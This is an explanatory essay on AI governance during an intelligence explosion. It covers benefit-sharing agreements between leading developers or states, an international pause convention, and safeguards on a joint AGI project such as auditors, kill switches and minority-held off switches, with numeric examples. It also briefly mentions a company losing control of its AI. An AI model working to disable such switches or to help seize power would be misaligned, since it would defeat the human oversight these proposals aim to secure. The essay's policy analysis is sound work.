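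Rivals could also keep competing but agree on what the winner must do. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements of this kind are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it won, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to share.

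Suppose two developers are competing for a prize of 100. Developer A has a 60% chance of winning and Developer B has a 40% chance. Each values a share at its square root, so the whole prize is worth 10 and a quarter of it is worth 5. They can let the winner take everything, or agree in advance that the winner will get 70 and the loser 30.

| Arrangement | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
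|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 70/30 split | 7.2 | 6.6 |

A's value under the split is 0.6 × √70 + 0.4 × √30, or about 7.2. Both developers gain by agreeing now. But if A wins before they agree, giving B 30 would reduce the prize's value to A from 10 to about 8.4.

The agreement would also make the race less intense. It would reduce the difference in value between winning and losing from 10 to about 2.9, so both developers would have less reason to try to win by neglecting safety.

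The opportunity to agree on a split begins to disappear before anyone wins. Developer A would reject the 70/30 split once it thought it had more than a 77% chance of winning, although it might still accept a split that gave the loser less. Overconfidence can also prevent agreement. If each developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, both will reject the 70/30 split, even though they cannot both be right.

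The example also depends on the developers valuing a share of the prize by its square root. If they valued 100 exactly twice as much as 50, no split could make both better off, because any expected gain for one would be an equal expected loss for the other. Most people's lives would improve far more with the first part of such a prize than with the last, but a ruler who wanted to impose an ideology on the whole world might value the last part just as much.

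Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that China might let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone in return for guarantees of Chinese sovereignty and a share of the benefits. The United States could then slow down without fear of losing its lead. But China would be giving up its ability to compete, so it would need very strong evidence that the United States would keep its promises.

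The same reasoning applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Once it is clear who is likely to gain such power from AI, those people will have a reason to resist limits on it.

### What would make the promise binding

In the example, A gains about 1.6 by breaking its promise after it wins. If B has an even chance of being able to punish A, A's loss from the punishment must be more than about 3.3 to deter it. But B may be unable to punish a country or company that controls superintelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same problem for agreements between people and AI. Negotiation usually works when both sides benefit from cooperating, and large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly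 for the weaker side.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could make promises binding. Two countries might program their automated armies to obey a treaty and let each other verify this, or they might rely on independent "treaty bots" to enforce it. Neither technology exists yet. The loser would also have to be sure that the winner had no other army free of the treaty's restrictions. Checking this would require inspections as demanding as those for a pause.

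Kill switches and divided model files could give the other members of a joint project some power over the winner, but only until the winner could train another model on chips the others did not control. Distributing some of the power before anyone wins would be safer. If B already had enough data centres and chip factories on its own territory, A would have to attack B to take everything, instead of just refusing to share.

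Countries could also negotiate while the leader in AI still needs the others. Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026) would have the United States promise to pause frontier development for a month when a panel of experts decides that an explosion is beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help write treaties on AI, new weapons and resources in space. At that stage, these countries could still press the United States, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment.

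The United States could pause for a month and keep its lead if it were well over a month ahead. But a month is very little time to write several treaties, so governments would have to do most of the work beforehand. Forethought considers the objection that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. It replies that the United States might choose to comply anyway, and that the treaties could require further AI development to take place in an international project. The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on American goodwill.

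If AI made permanent promises possible, people could bind themselves to a mistake. *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a period such as 20 years unless people renew them.

### Who controls the controllers

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but objects that a few companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and what research they may do. A single project could concentrate power even more. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens to the world and gives power back only if it chooses to. For this reason, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more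 harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain.

A race can also concentrate power, since the winner may end up with all of it. The case for a joint project therefore depends on whether its members could control it better than anyone could control the winner of a race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. These safeguards could stop a faction within the project from seizing power, but they would be much weaker if the project's leaders controlled the auditors.

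Developers could also train their AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. A plotter would then look for an AI without that training, so governments would have to require every developer to do the same.

Another proposal would have several states pool their compute. An international organisation would put most of the chips used for frontier AI in a few closely monitored sites and develop AI there. It could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could activate remote off switches. As a last resort, a state could attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

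Letting a minority of members shut down the sites makes it harder for the organisation to abuse its power. Suppose there are ten members, each with an independent 60% chance of recognising a dangerous project and a 10% chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one. If any three members can stop a project, they will stop 99% of dangerous projects and 7% of safe ones. If six are needed, they will stop only 63% of dangerous projects but almost no safe ones. The lower threshold is better if a seizure of power would be much worse than an unnecessary delay.

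But a country hosting a site might seize it and disable the switches. The other members would then have to consider attacking a country that might have nuclear weapons. The United States would also have the most to give up, since it has most of the world's AI compute.

Regulators could abuse their power even without a joint project. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow research at every company except one it favours. A law could make such favouritism harder by basing pauses on published measurements, applying the same threshold to every company, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. But a government with no power to order a pause could not stop a company that was losing control of its AI.

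### Whether steering encourages the race

Planning for an explosion could make one seem inevitable and weaken efforts to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but they fear that American talk of a race could provoke it into one. Some plans for steering would also speed up AI development directly. Forethought's proposed joint project, for example, would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as otherwise. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in return for more control over its development. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would instead begin with a halt and leave a globally monitored project for later.

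The objection applies most strongly to plans that depend on getting ahead, and much less to defences, shared safety research and oversight of data centres, which would also help to sustain a halt. Agreements to share the benefits could make a halt easier to negotiate by making winning less valuable.

Steering can be worthwhile even if it makes prevention less likely. Suppose efforts to prevent an explosion have a 20% chance of success, and an explosion would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is then 24%. If steering reduced the chance of prevention to 15% but lowered the risk from an explosion to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 17%. But if it lowered the risk from an explosion only to 29%, the overall risk would rise to about 25%.
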